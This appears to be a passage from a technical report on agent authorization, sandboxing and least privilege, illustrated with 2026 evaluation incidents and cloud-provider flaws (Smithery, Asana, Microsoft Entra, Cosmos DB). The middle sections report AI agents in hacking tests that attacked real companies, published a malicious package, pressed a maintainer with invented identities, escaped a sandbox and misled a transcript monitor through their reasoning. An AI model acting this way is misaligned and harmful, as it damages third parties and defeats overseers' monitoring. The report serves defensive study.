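People can write strict rules for tasks they understand. On ASB, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 3.9 percent to zero by writing the rules themselves. Most of the attacks that had succeeded used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of the tools the task needed, and a person who knew which tools to trust could tell them apart. But people cannot write new rules for every request, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone.

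A model can write the rules quickly, and an attacker has the least chance to mislead it before it has read any outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents by having a model predict the permissions the whole task will need before it sees any repository text or tool output. If the agent later delegates part of the work to another agent, that agent can receive no permissions beyond those predicted. The prediction still has to be accurate, and a request to fix a bug may not show which files the repair will involve.

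Letting the policy change during the task solves that problem but exposes the policy's author to planted text. *Extending the Formalism* criticizes Progent for this, since a malicious tool result could lead it to relax its own rules. The solver check described in the May 2026 version of Progent's paper prevents it from doing so silently. The check does not help if the user approves the change, or if a vague request made the initial rules too broad.

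*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but did not authorize each call by default. An agent allowed to send money could send any amount to anyone. Many developers will therefore have to add checks on each call themselves.

A policy that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. One older defense in Progent's tests asked a model to remove every tool that the task did not need. It completed fewer of the users' tasks than Progent did and also stopped fewer attacks. Tasks failed when it removed a tool they turned out to need, and because it did not check arguments, an attacker could use any remaining tool with any arguments.

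Confusing permission names can also cause false refusals. In MiniScope's tests, the leading models usually selected enough permissions to finish the job, but they made more mistakes with Microsoft Outlook when a plan had several steps. Zhu and colleagues blame these mistakes on names like "Mail.ReadWrite", which seems to allow everything "Mail.Read" does, but doesn't.

AgentDojo measures whether the agent finished the user's task, so it does not directly show how often a defense refuses legitimate calls. An agent may fail because of a false refusal or its own mistake, and it may also finish the task another way after a false refusal. Iyer and Babu separately count tasks that failed because a necessary tool never appeared. Such counts matter because people who keep running into false refusals are likely to grant broader permissions.

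A policy can be correct for each call and still allow too much in total. For example, a rule that lets an agent read 20 emails at a time does not limit how many times it can do so unless someone adds a cap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 89 sources, identifies limits on such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems.

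### Agents that use a screen or a command line

Progent and CaMeL need tools with clear meanings, such as send_email. Some agents instead operate a browser or computer by clicking and typing, so every action uses the same few tools. A rule that allows clicking lets the agent click "Delete account" as well as "Next page".

Shi and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's clicks to one region of the screen, such as the window of one application. This could keep the agent out of other applications, but it would not stop the agent from clicking dangerous buttons in the one it is using. Scrolling the page can also change which button is under a given point.

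Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more promising system, ceLLMate, which checks the messages a browser sends to websites. Posting a comment on GitLab issue 745 produces a message with a recognizable meaning, however the agent navigates the site. ceLLMate can allow that message and block one that would delete the project. Website developers have to describe what the messages mean, and predicting the right rules from a user's request is still an open research problem. The method also does not cover actions inside a desktop program that sends no such messages.

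Coding agents that use a command line are similarly hard to limit. The agent in *Authority Is Not a String* has one tool for reading files, two for changing them, and bash, which runs commands. Permission to use bash can amount to permission for everything else, because a command can read, change or delete files and contact other computers. The system recognizes some common commands that only read or search, such as grep and find. But a coding agent also has to run programs that it has just written or downloaded, and the system can't tell from a program's name what it will do. The machine then has to limit the program by restricting which files its account can open and which network addresses it can reach.

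## Agents with more internet access than intended, 2026

Network access is also a permission, although no service issues a token for it. A firewall or *sandbox* (an isolated environment for running programs) determines which addresses an agent can contact. An agent with an open connection can send requests to any public server. A token's issuer decides what the token gives access to, but an agent with an open connection can also get into any stranger's system that has a weakness it can exploit. An agent with a more capable model can therefore get into more systems over the same connection.

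In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that agents had acted against real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers could not patch the systems at risk because outside parties owned them.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A configuration mistake in test environments built by a partner company, Irregular, gave the model internet access, although the prompts stated that it had none. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional.

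In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered strangers' systems after trying to abort its task.

Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

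As in the PocketOS deletion, no attacker had deceived the agents, and they were trying to finish their assigned tasks. But PocketOS's agent used a valid token that its owner had left in a file, while these agents started without credentials for their targets. A narrower token could not have helped, because the excess permission was the network connection.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the internet access was real, the model still took offensive actions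 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the false statement in the prompt might therefore not have been enough.

### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

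In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The actions took place between July 25 and 28, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on the last day.

The prompts did not forbid the agents from acting against outsiders. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended scope, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

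### No network, a list, or instructions

An operator can cut off the network, allow only listed destinations, or leave access open and tell the agent what not to do. The table shows how each limit would apply to the events above if it worked as intended and the list included PyPI and GitHub, where an agent might get tools.

| Limit | Attacks on unrelated companies' systems | Malicious package on PyPI | Malicious code proposed on GitHub | What the test loses |
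|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Stops them | Stops it | Stops it | Downloads during the run, and some realism |
| List of permitted destinations | Stops them | Stops it only if the agent cannot get an account or upload | Stops it only if the agent cannot get an account | Tools from other sites |
| Open access with instructions | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Very little |

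Blocking an agent's network access protects third parties even if the operator doesn't know who they are. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. It now asks outside testers to allow only a connection to the model itself by default, and to verify this before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Operators can make up for some of the lost access by installing the necessary tools in advance, but a test without the internet may underestimate what a model could do with it.

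Isolation can also fail. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, so one mistake removed the limit. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Restricting a client therefore depends on fixing vulnerabilities in the software that enforces the restriction.

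Neither set of real incidents shows whether clear instructions work. The statement "you have no internet access" describes a model's environment but does not forbid anything, so Anthropic now advises testers to write "you should not access the internet." Some evidence suggests that such wording helps. When researchers added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

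But instructions did not make the models reliable. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Across eight models, the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action ranged from 12 percent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 82 percent (Mythos 5). For the newer Mythos 5.1, it was 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models acted this way only when they reasoned, correctly, that the situation was fake in some respect.

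*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss such results. In the paper's simulated versions of the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models.

An instruction would have to be extremely effective to protect strangers over many runs. Suppose it reduced the rate of harmful behavior to one run in a hundred. In 122 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful run would still be about 71 percent:

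`1 − 0.99^122 ≈ 0.71`

AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used.

Monitoring can make open access safer if it stops actions before they take effect. Anthropic has built such a monitor and reports that it reliably catches behavior like that in the four incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

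Since the incidents, both organizations have moved toward stricter limits on network access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and then resumed most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says open internet access is no longer standard in those tests. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

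### What a destination list cannot separate

A list of permitted destinations limits where an agent can connect, but not necessarily what it does there. An agent that needs Python packages has to download them from PyPI, which also accepts uploads from the public. Some services receive uploads at a separate address, which the operator can leave off the list. Others use the same address for reading and writing, so the operator needs a filter that inspects each request and blocks writes.

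A list would probably have stopped Mythos 5's upload anyway, because the model had to use other websites before it could open a PyPI account. But it would not have needed those sites if it had found credentials for an existing account in its test environment. A list also restricts only the agent's own connections, so it would have blocked the model from connecting to the security company's database but had no effect on the fifteen computers that installed the package once it was public.

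GitHub hosts the projects of millions of people under one address, so a list of allowed sites that lets an agent download a tool from one project also lets it contact the maintainers of every other public project. Such a list would not have stopped AISI's agents from leaving messages for each other, but it would have blocked the separate file-transfer service through which an agent sent material to real people, unless the list included that service.

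Withholding a GitHub token does not solve this, because anyone can open an account. The token limits the triage agent in the earlier example only while the agent uses it. An agent that can register a new account can get permissions its operator never granted, such as the right to comment on strangers' projects. GitHub's permission checks would work as designed and would treat the agent as an ordinary new user.

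One solution is to keep copies of approved packages on the operator's own server and let the agent contact only that server. The agent can then download tools without access to a public upload page, but it might attack the server itself. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) cites an incident, analyzed by GitLab, in which a model escaped through a permitted package server. It recommends that every permitted service make its own authorization checks instead of trusting whatever comes from the sandbox.

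### One operator or thousands of targets

An operator can restrict its agent much faster than the owners of the systems it might attack can fix them. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and stopped its hacking tests the same day. It notified the three organizations then known to be affected on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30. Closing one connection would have protected all 9,000 of the internal model's scanning targets, and nobody could have warned them all in time.

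One correction can also apply to several operators when they share a vendor. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links breaches at three AI labs to a single vendor.

But restricting these agents does not fix the weaknesses they exploited. Anthropic reports that the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques and needed no complex vulnerability, so a criminal, or an agent with a less careful operator, could find the same weaknesses. After the Capital One theft, AWS could make its metadata service safer for many customers, but these weaknesses were in separate organizations' systems, and each had to fix its own.

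The expected loss from all clients and services together can be written as:

`L = sum over clients i and services j of p(i,j) × D(i,j)`

Here p(i,j) is the chance that client i harms service j in a given year, and D(i,j) is the damage if it does. The terms form a grid with a row for each client and a column for each service. Cutting off a client's network access removes its row, while fixing a flaw in a service removes the part of its column that depends on that flaw.

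In an invented example, 50 clients are equally likely to harm each of 9,000 services and would do equal damage. Restricting one client reduces the risk to every service by 2 percent. Repairing one service removes all of that service's risk but only about 0.01 percent of the total. A client's operator can therefore reduce total risk more than a service's owner can, though the owner can do more to protect that particular service. If one client poses most of the risk, restricting it reduces the risk by much more than 2 percent, but a service's owner cannot make other people restrict their agents.

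PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, and would do the same whether the uploader was an agent or a criminal, but fifteen systems had already installed it. The security company's scanner installed packages to check them for malware, yet it held credentials for other parts of the company. Least privilege would have helped the victim here, because a scanner that runs unknown code should hold no credentials that work elsewhere.

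GitHub had no obvious flaw to fix, because it is supposed to let strangers open accounts and propose code. The project was safe because its maintainer reviewed the proposal and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious also opened it in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and were stopped by people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

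## Smithery, 2025: many customers' keys on one shared host

The scanner that Mythos 5 exploited ran unknown code while holding credentials for other parts of its company. In June 2025, researchers found a similar arrangement at Smithery, which runs MCP servers. Smithery's build system processed code from strangers on a machine that also held a credential for more than 3,000 applications.

### How keys reach the host

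Smithery keeps a public registry of MCP servers and runs many of them for their developers. A developer puts a server's code on GitHub, and Smithery packages it as a container image (a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run). Smithery then runs the image on machines rented from Fly.io, the hosting company that uses macaroons. Other people can connect their AI applications to the server without installing anything.

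Most of these servers call another service, so they need the user's key for it. In 2025, Smithery's *Session Configuration* told users to encode such keys in the web address they connected to or, preferably, to save them at Smithery as a profile. Smithery's *Data Policy* described configuration data passed to hosted servers as "ephemeral and not stored", so saved profiles were presumably an exception. Keys that Smithery did not store still passed through its machines and through code that the server's developer controlled.

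### The flaw and its repair

GitGuardian, a security company, found that anyone who submitted a server could make the build system include files from outside that server's code. Its researchers submitted a test server and obtained the credential that Smithery used to store finished images at Fly.io.

The credential could do much more than store images. It covered Smithery's whole organization at Fly.io, which had 3,243 applications. Most were hosted MCP servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. Whoever held the credential could run any program on any of them. The researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found a key for Brave, a web search service. They concluded that the same method could have exposed thousands of customers' keys for hundreds of services.

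GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13, 2025, three days after discovering it. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed the repair on June 15. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, reports no indication that criminals exploited the flaw. GitGuardian also found no evidence of exploitation, but does not say what was checked. A theft could have been hard to notice because, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns, requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the service that receives them.

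The flaw was in the system that built the servers, so a customer who chose a server with a clean security scan was no safer from it. Smithery already had such scans, and customers could see them. Invariant Labs' *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025) reported in April that the company's tool now scanned every MCP server on Smithery for vulnerabilities.

### What a narrower credential would have contained

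GitGuardian points out that Fly.io uses the same type of token for storing images and for controlling machines. Only the tokens' permissions differ, which makes mistakes easy. Fly.io's *Access tokens* lists ready-made tokens for a whole organization, a single application and a few narrower jobs, but none just for storing images. It advises customers to use the narrowest token that works, although Fly.io's tokens last 20 years by default.

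Smithery could probably have used tokens that were each limited to a single application. If each build had received a token for only the application it was building, the same flaw would have exposed one application, the researchers' own test server, instead of 3,243. Fly.io lets these tokens manage connections to the organization's private network, so an intruder might still have been able to reach other servers. Taking them over would have required another weakness.

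If a token that could only store images could overwrite any image, an attacker could still have replaced another developer's server with a malicious version and waited for Smithery to start it. The token had to be limited to one application's data as well as to storing images.

Creating a token for each build would have required little manual work. The leaked credential was a macaroon, so Smithery's software could have restricted a copy to one application without contacting Fly.io, as a reply in *fly tokens cannot create new tokens* confirms. But Smithery would have had to keep the original on a separate system and send only the restricted copy to the build machine. GitGuardian does not report whether the replacement credential had fewer permissions than the leaked one.

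### Two customers on one server

Suppose Ana and Ben connect their agents to the same GitHub server hosted by Smithery. Ana's key can only read the issues in one private repository, while Ben's key has administrator access to forty repositories. An attacker takes over the server and records both keys as they arrive.

| What the attacker does | Ana's read-only key | Ben's administrator key |
|---|---|---|
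| Calls GitHub with the key | Reads one repository's issues | Reads, changes or deletes forty repositories |
| Records GitHub's replies | Sees the issues that Ana's agent requests | Sees whatever Ben's agent requests |
| Alters the replies | Can plant instructions for Ana's agent | Can plant instructions for Ben's agent |

Ana's narrow key limits what the attacker can do at GitHub and what GitHub data the replies can contain. It does not protect her agent from altered replies, which GitGuardian lists among the dangers of a compromised server. If the agent can also send email through another MCP server, the attacker could plant an instruction in a reply to forward her messages. Only a limit on her email credential would help against that.

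Neither Ana nor Ben can make a break-in on the shared host less likely. Using the invented figures from the triage example, suppose the host has a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, Ana's key puts $2,000 at risk, and Ben's puts $400,000 at risk. The expected yearly loss from misuse of the keys is $40 for Ana and $8,000 for Ben. If Ben narrows his key's permissions to match Ana's, his expected loss also falls to $40, but hers doesn't change. If Smithery instead narrows its own credentials so that nine in ten break-ins no longer reach other customers' servers, expected losses fall by 90 percent for every customer, to $4 for Ana and $800 for Ben.

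Ana could keep her key off the shared host by using GitHub's own MCP server or running a server on her computer. But the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the AI application that starts it, so a malicious or faulty one could copy or destroy her files.

### Least privilege inside the provider

Smithery is an upstream service to Ana's agent and a client of Fly.io. Giving its build system a narrower token would therefore both restrict a client and secure an upstream service. In the formula for expected loss, it would lower Smithery's D_client, the damage when one of its programs fails, and Ana's p_intermediary, the chance that a break-in reaches her key.

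Restricting clients and securing upstream services are therefore partly the same work. A large service consists of many programs that call each other, and securing it includes giving each program only the permissions it needs. It also includes ordinary repairs, such as the one Smithery had to make to the faulty check in its build system. Different people also have to do the work. Ana can narrow her GitHub key, but only Smithery can narrow its build token, just as only Capital One could narrow its firewall's role.

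### MCP's rules on passing tokens

Two MCP rules limit where a stolen token works. According to *Atlas survey* (2026), both date from the revision of June 18, 2025, three days after Smithery finished its repair. Both remain in the revision of July 28, 2026, which WorkOS (2026) described as current in September.

One rule ties each token to a single MCP server, called the token's *audience*. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends the same restriction for OAuth in general, partly because an attacker may take over a service and collect the tokens sent to it. The rule works only if the authorization server supports it. WorkOS reports that developers still often leave out both the client's request for a token tied to a specific server and that server's check of the token's audience.

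The other rule forbids *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server forwards its client's token to another service. If Ana's agent sends a token to an MCP server for GitHub, that server must not use the token at GitHub. It needs a second token from GitHub's authorization server.

The Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for this rule. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token to access the others. A client with a token that GitHub accepts could also call GitHub directly and bypass any limits or monitoring on the MCP server. Passthrough can also make GitHub's logs show the wrong sender for a request, which makes a break-in harder to investigate.

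### What the rules would have changed at Smithery

These rules would not have protected the Brave key. They apply to OAuth tokens, and authorization in MCP is optional. The Brave key was an ordinary API key, with no named recipient for a server to check. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers relied on long-lived keys of this kind.

Even if every server at Smithery had used OAuth and followed the current rules, an attacker could still have done a lot of damage. The token from Ana's agent would have worked only at the MCP server, which the attacker already controlled. But the server also needs its own token for GitHub. An attacker running programs on the server could copy that token and use it at GitHub, as the Drift thieves did with tokens at Salesforce. OAuth could have limited the damage if the GitHub token had narrow scopes and expired quickly.

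When an MCP server needs a user's key for another service, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) forbids it from requesting passwords or API keys through a form in the AI application. The server must instead send the user to a web page and collect the key there. Vercel confirms that the July 2026 revision keeps this requirement. The requirement keeps the key out of the language model's input and the application's logs, but an attacker inside the server could still get it. The server also stores users' keys for later requests, so an attacker might find more keys there than by recording the traffic for an hour.

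The current specification forbids putting access tokens in web addresses, which programs often record in their logs. Smithery's 2025 instructions let users put API keys there in an encoded form that anyone can decode. Applying the same rule to those keys would have made leaks through logs less likely, but it would not have kept the keys from GitGuardian's researchers, who could read the traffic itself. Smithery's *Session Configuration* now advises developers to have users send secrets in headers, a separate part of the request, but the default is still the web address.

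### What customers can limit now

By July 2026, Smithery was storing customers' credentials and renewing their OAuth tokens automatically. It encrypts the credentials, and customers can use them through Smithery but cannot read them back. So someone who steals a customer's Smithery key can't copy the customer's stored GitHub credential. But Smithery's own software must be able to use the credential, so an attacker who controlled that software could probably use it too. Because the credentials are stored, the attacker would not have to wait for each user to connect.

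Customers can also give an agent a limited token for Smithery itself. Smithery's *Token Scoping* describes tokens that cover only one user's connections, allow only certain operations and last at most 24 hours. The feature was still in preview in July 2026. Leaving out a limit makes the token broader, and no limit applies to individual tools. An agent that can call tools on a GitHub connection could therefore delete a repository as well as list issues, if the server offers both tools and the GitHub credential allows both actions.

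Such a token limits what a deceived agent can do through Smithery. It would not have protected against the June 2025 flaw, because the researchers reached the servers through Fly.io and did not need a customer's Smithery token.

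## Asana and Microsoft Entra, 2025: services that mixed up their customers

At Smithery, an attacker had to take over a shared machine to reach other customers' keys. In 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, and Microsoft each fixed a service that could give one customer another customer's data without a takeover.

### A check that only the provider can make

Before a multi-tenant service returns anything, it has to establish that the caller and the data belong to the same tenant, and that the tenant's own settings let this caller see the data. A client c should be able to read an item x only if:

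`tenant(c) = tenant(x) and x is in allowed(c)`

The first condition is tenant isolation. The row-level rule in the Supabase example was a small version of it.

Customers control only the second condition, for instance by choosing which projects an employee may open. But the provider's software stores those settings, determines whose settings apply to a request, and enforces them. If the software identifies the wrong tenant, it may apply a customer's settings to the wrong person or not check them at all.

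### Asana's MCP server

Asana released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that AI applications such as ChatGPT could search and update a company's projects. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the server apparently had a bug from the start that could show one organization's data to another's users. Asana found the bug on June 4, took the server offline and fixed the code. On June 16 it notified every customer that had at least one user of the server. These were roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

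The data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). Asana said it had not been hacked, and UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another company's data. But Asana asked customers to check the data they had obtained from the server and delete anything that was not theirs, so it evidently could not rule out that someone had. Nudge Security advises checking AI-written summaries too, where an agent could have included another company's data without the reader noticing.

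### Whose permissions limited the exposure

Asana told customers that the exposure stayed within the MCP user's permissions. But a leak between two companies involves two MCP users, and the statement does not specify whose permissions applied, so it is unclear whether least privilege limited the exposure.

Suppose Mia works at company A and can open ten of its forty projects. Noah works at company B, and both have connected an AI application to Asana. If a fault mixed up their sessions, Mia's permissions could have limited what Noah was able to see to her ten projects. In that case, company A could have reduced its exposure by having Mia connect through an account that could open only one project.

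If Noah's permissions set the limit, company A's settings would not have mattered. Noah has no permissions at company A, so the limit would have to come from his permissions at company B. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, reports that users could access the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. Noah can read tasks at company B, so he might have been able to read tasks at company A.

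The public evidence slightly favors the first reading. UpGuard reports that affected companies could ask Asana for a list of the MCP users whose data others might have read. Such a list would be most useful if the leak depended on what those users could see. Asana's choice of whom to notify is also consistent with this reading, although it would have needed to contact the same customers as possible recipients of other customers' data. Asana promised a formal report on the cause, but only to those who asked for it.

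Even on the first reading, a careful customer had few ways to limit an agent's access. Asana's *MCP Tools Reference* states that its MCP connections do not use scopes, so a token covers every tool, including those that change or delete data. A companion guide from Asana adds that the token covers tools introduced later. The token's only limit is the permissions of the person who authorizes the connection. If the same rules applied in May 2025, company A would have needed a separate Asana account with access to only a few projects to restrict its agent, and the agent could not have answered questions about the others.

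Not connecting was the surest protection, since Asana notified only customers with MCP users. Cautious companies also had a reason to wait, because Asana described the server as an experimental beta on its *MCP Server* page and warned of bugs. But one employee connecting was enough to put a company among the thousand customers. In 2026, Asana still lets administrators block MCP applications themselves only on its top plans. It tells other customers to ask its support staff, and those instructions cover only the older beta version.

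### A Microsoft token that could name anyone

Many organizations use Microsoft Entra ID to sign people in to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's Azure cloud and other companies' software. It keeps a directory of each customer's users, groups, applications and administrators. The most powerful administrators, called Global Admins, can change anything in the directory and give themselves access to the customer's email, files and cloud servers.

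In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as a Global Admin for almost any Microsoft Entra customer. His *One Token to rule them all* (2025) traces the flaw to an internal type of token and a missing check.

Microsoft's services often call each other on a user's behalf. To do this, the email service Exchange obtains an *Actor token*, a signed token that lets it act for users in one tenant. For each call, Exchange puts the Actor token inside a second token that names a particular user. The outer token is unsigned, but the receiving service accepts the name because the Actor token inside is genuine.

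Whoever holds an Actor token can therefore act as anyone in the tenant, and Microsoft cannot cancel the token during the 24 hours it is valid. The danger is greater because people outside Microsoft can get one too. As the administrator of a test tenant, Mollema could add a credential to the Exchange application there and use it to request an Actor token.

So far, this gave power only over a tenant that Mollema already controlled. The outer token also specifies which tenant the request is for, and the receiving service should confirm that Microsoft issued the Actor token for that same tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing directories, did not check this, which extended Mollema's power to other tenants.

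Mollema discovered this by putting a second test tenant's identifier in the outer token and sending it to the old interface. The interface returned an error that the user did not exist in that tenant, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user. When Mollema named a real user there, the interface returned the data. As with Hardy's compiler, the name of the target was separate from the authority to act on it, and nothing checked one against the other.

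An attacker would also have needed a tenant's identifier, which is public, and a user's internal number. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess one within minutes or hours. A user's number was also visible in the directory of any other organization where that user had a guest account. Mollema tested the steps only in test tenants, but estimates that an attacker following guest accounts from tenant to tenant could have collected enough information within minutes to take over most of the world's tenants.

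### Why customers' rules and logs did not help

Entra customers can write Conditional Access rules that require, for example, a company laptop or a second proof of identity at sign-in. These rules did not apply to Actor tokens. An attacker could write the outer token without contacting Entra, so there was no sign-in to block. Mollema writes that no setting could have protected an individual tenant. Having fewer administrators would not have helped either, since an attacker needed only one to impersonate.

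Logs would have revealed little about an attack. Microsoft did not record requests for Actor tokens, and any record would have been in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. The old interface did not log calls that only read data, so an attacker could have copied a whole directory without being logged. Changes usually appeared in the victim's log, but under the name of the impersonated administrator. The only unusual detail was that the entry also gave the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search that customers could use to look for past changes with this pattern.

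Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and on July 17 Microsoft corrected the old interface worldwide by making the service compare the two tenants. On August 6 it also stopped customers from using an application's credentials to get Actor tokens for that interface. This second change applied least privilege inside the provider, because it reserved a powerful token for the services that needed it. Either change would have blocked Mollema's attack.

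Microsoft's public notice of the flaw, *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025), states that nobody had exploited the vulnerability and that customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft first rated an attack as complex, then changed this to low complexity the day after Mollema published the details. The revised notice gives a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Microsoft based its statement about exploitation on internal records, and customers had no logs of their own to check whether anyone had read their directories.

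Microsoft's fix protected every affected tenant at once, whereas AWS had left customers to enforce its safer metadata service themselves. Mollema still criticizes Actor tokens in general and notes that Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use them.

### Two tenants and one faulty check

Suppose tenant A keeps forty projects in a shared service, and its agent has a token for all of them. Tenant A then narrows the token to one project. An attacker runs tenant B, which can be an account that anyone could open. The attacker can give B's client every permission that B has.

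While tenant isolation works, B's client can reach none of A's projects, and narrowing A's token cuts what a deceived agent could expose from forty projects to one. When isolation fails, A's total exposure combines two sets:

`exposed(A) = allowed(A's client) ∪ leaked(B's client)`

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. Narrowing A's token shrinks the first set and may also shrink the second, depending on the fault.

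| Fault in the service | A's projects that B's client can reach if A's token covers forty | If A's token covers one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B's client can act as any of A's users (Entra) | 40 | 40 |
| B's client can read the same types of data in every tenant (Asana, if the recipient's permissions set the limit) | Up to 40 | Up to 40 |
| B's client receives whatever A's client could read (Asana, if the victim's permissions set the limit) | 40 | 1 |

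In the second and third rows, the service never checks A's token when it answers B, so B's client could reach the projects even if A deleted the token. In the last row, however, the leak passes through A's own client, so it can expose only what that client is allowed to reach. A customer usually cannot know in advance which kind of fault a service will have, so a narrow token is still worth having, but it cannot be the customer's only defense.

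### Cosmos DB, 2026

Customers can also restrict which networks may reach their data, but this protection too fails if the provider's faulty software enforces it. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published on July 30, 2026, describes such a failure in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service that also stores data for Microsoft's own Teams, Copilot and Entra ID.

Researchers at Wiz, a security company, sent a specially written query to their own Cosmos DB database. Cosmos DB translated queries in Gremlin, one of its query languages, into program code. A gap in the restrictions on this code let the query run the researchers' commands on the gateway, a shared service that carries out customers' queries.

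The gateway opened each customer's database with that account's primary key, which allowed reading and writing. It got these keys using a signing key that worked for every account on the service. An attacker with the signing key could have looked up a chosen organization in Microsoft's list of accounts, obtained its primary key and taken over its databases.

Customers who had limited their databases to a private network were exposed as well, because the gateway also enforced those limits. So were customers who did not use Gremlin, because the signing key also worked for databases that used other query languages.

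Microsoft blocked the vulnerable entry point two days after Wiz reported it in November 2025, but did not finish replacing the signing key in all regions until July 2026. Until then, anyone who found another way into the gateway could presumably have used the key in the same way. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) quotes developers who defended the delay. The gateway needed the key for its everyday work, so Microsoft had to redesign how a very large service handled credentials.

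Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorized activity apart from Wiz's tests. InfoQ points out that neither company stated when the flaw first appeared or what period the logs covered, which makes this assurance hard to judge. Customers also cannot confirm that the repair worked.

Faults like these are not rare. In Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI called the Cosmos DB flaw serious but said researchers periodically find such problems in cloud services. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its service for running customers' programs could have exposed data that earlier programs had left on disks.

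### What a customer can still do

A customer can keep some data where the service cannot access it, or avoid using the part of the service that fails. The table gives estimates of how four such defenses would have worked in these cases.

| Defense | Asana | Entra | Cosmos DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store less | Less to expose | Less to read, but no protection from a takeover | Less to expose |
| Encrypt data before uploading it | Hides the contents | Impossible for data that Entra needs to sign people in | Hides the contents, but does not prevent deletion |
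| Use a separate instance | Protects, if one is available | Probably protects against attackers outside it | Protects, if the customer runs the database |
| Turn off the faulty interface | Apparently protects | No setting available | No effect |

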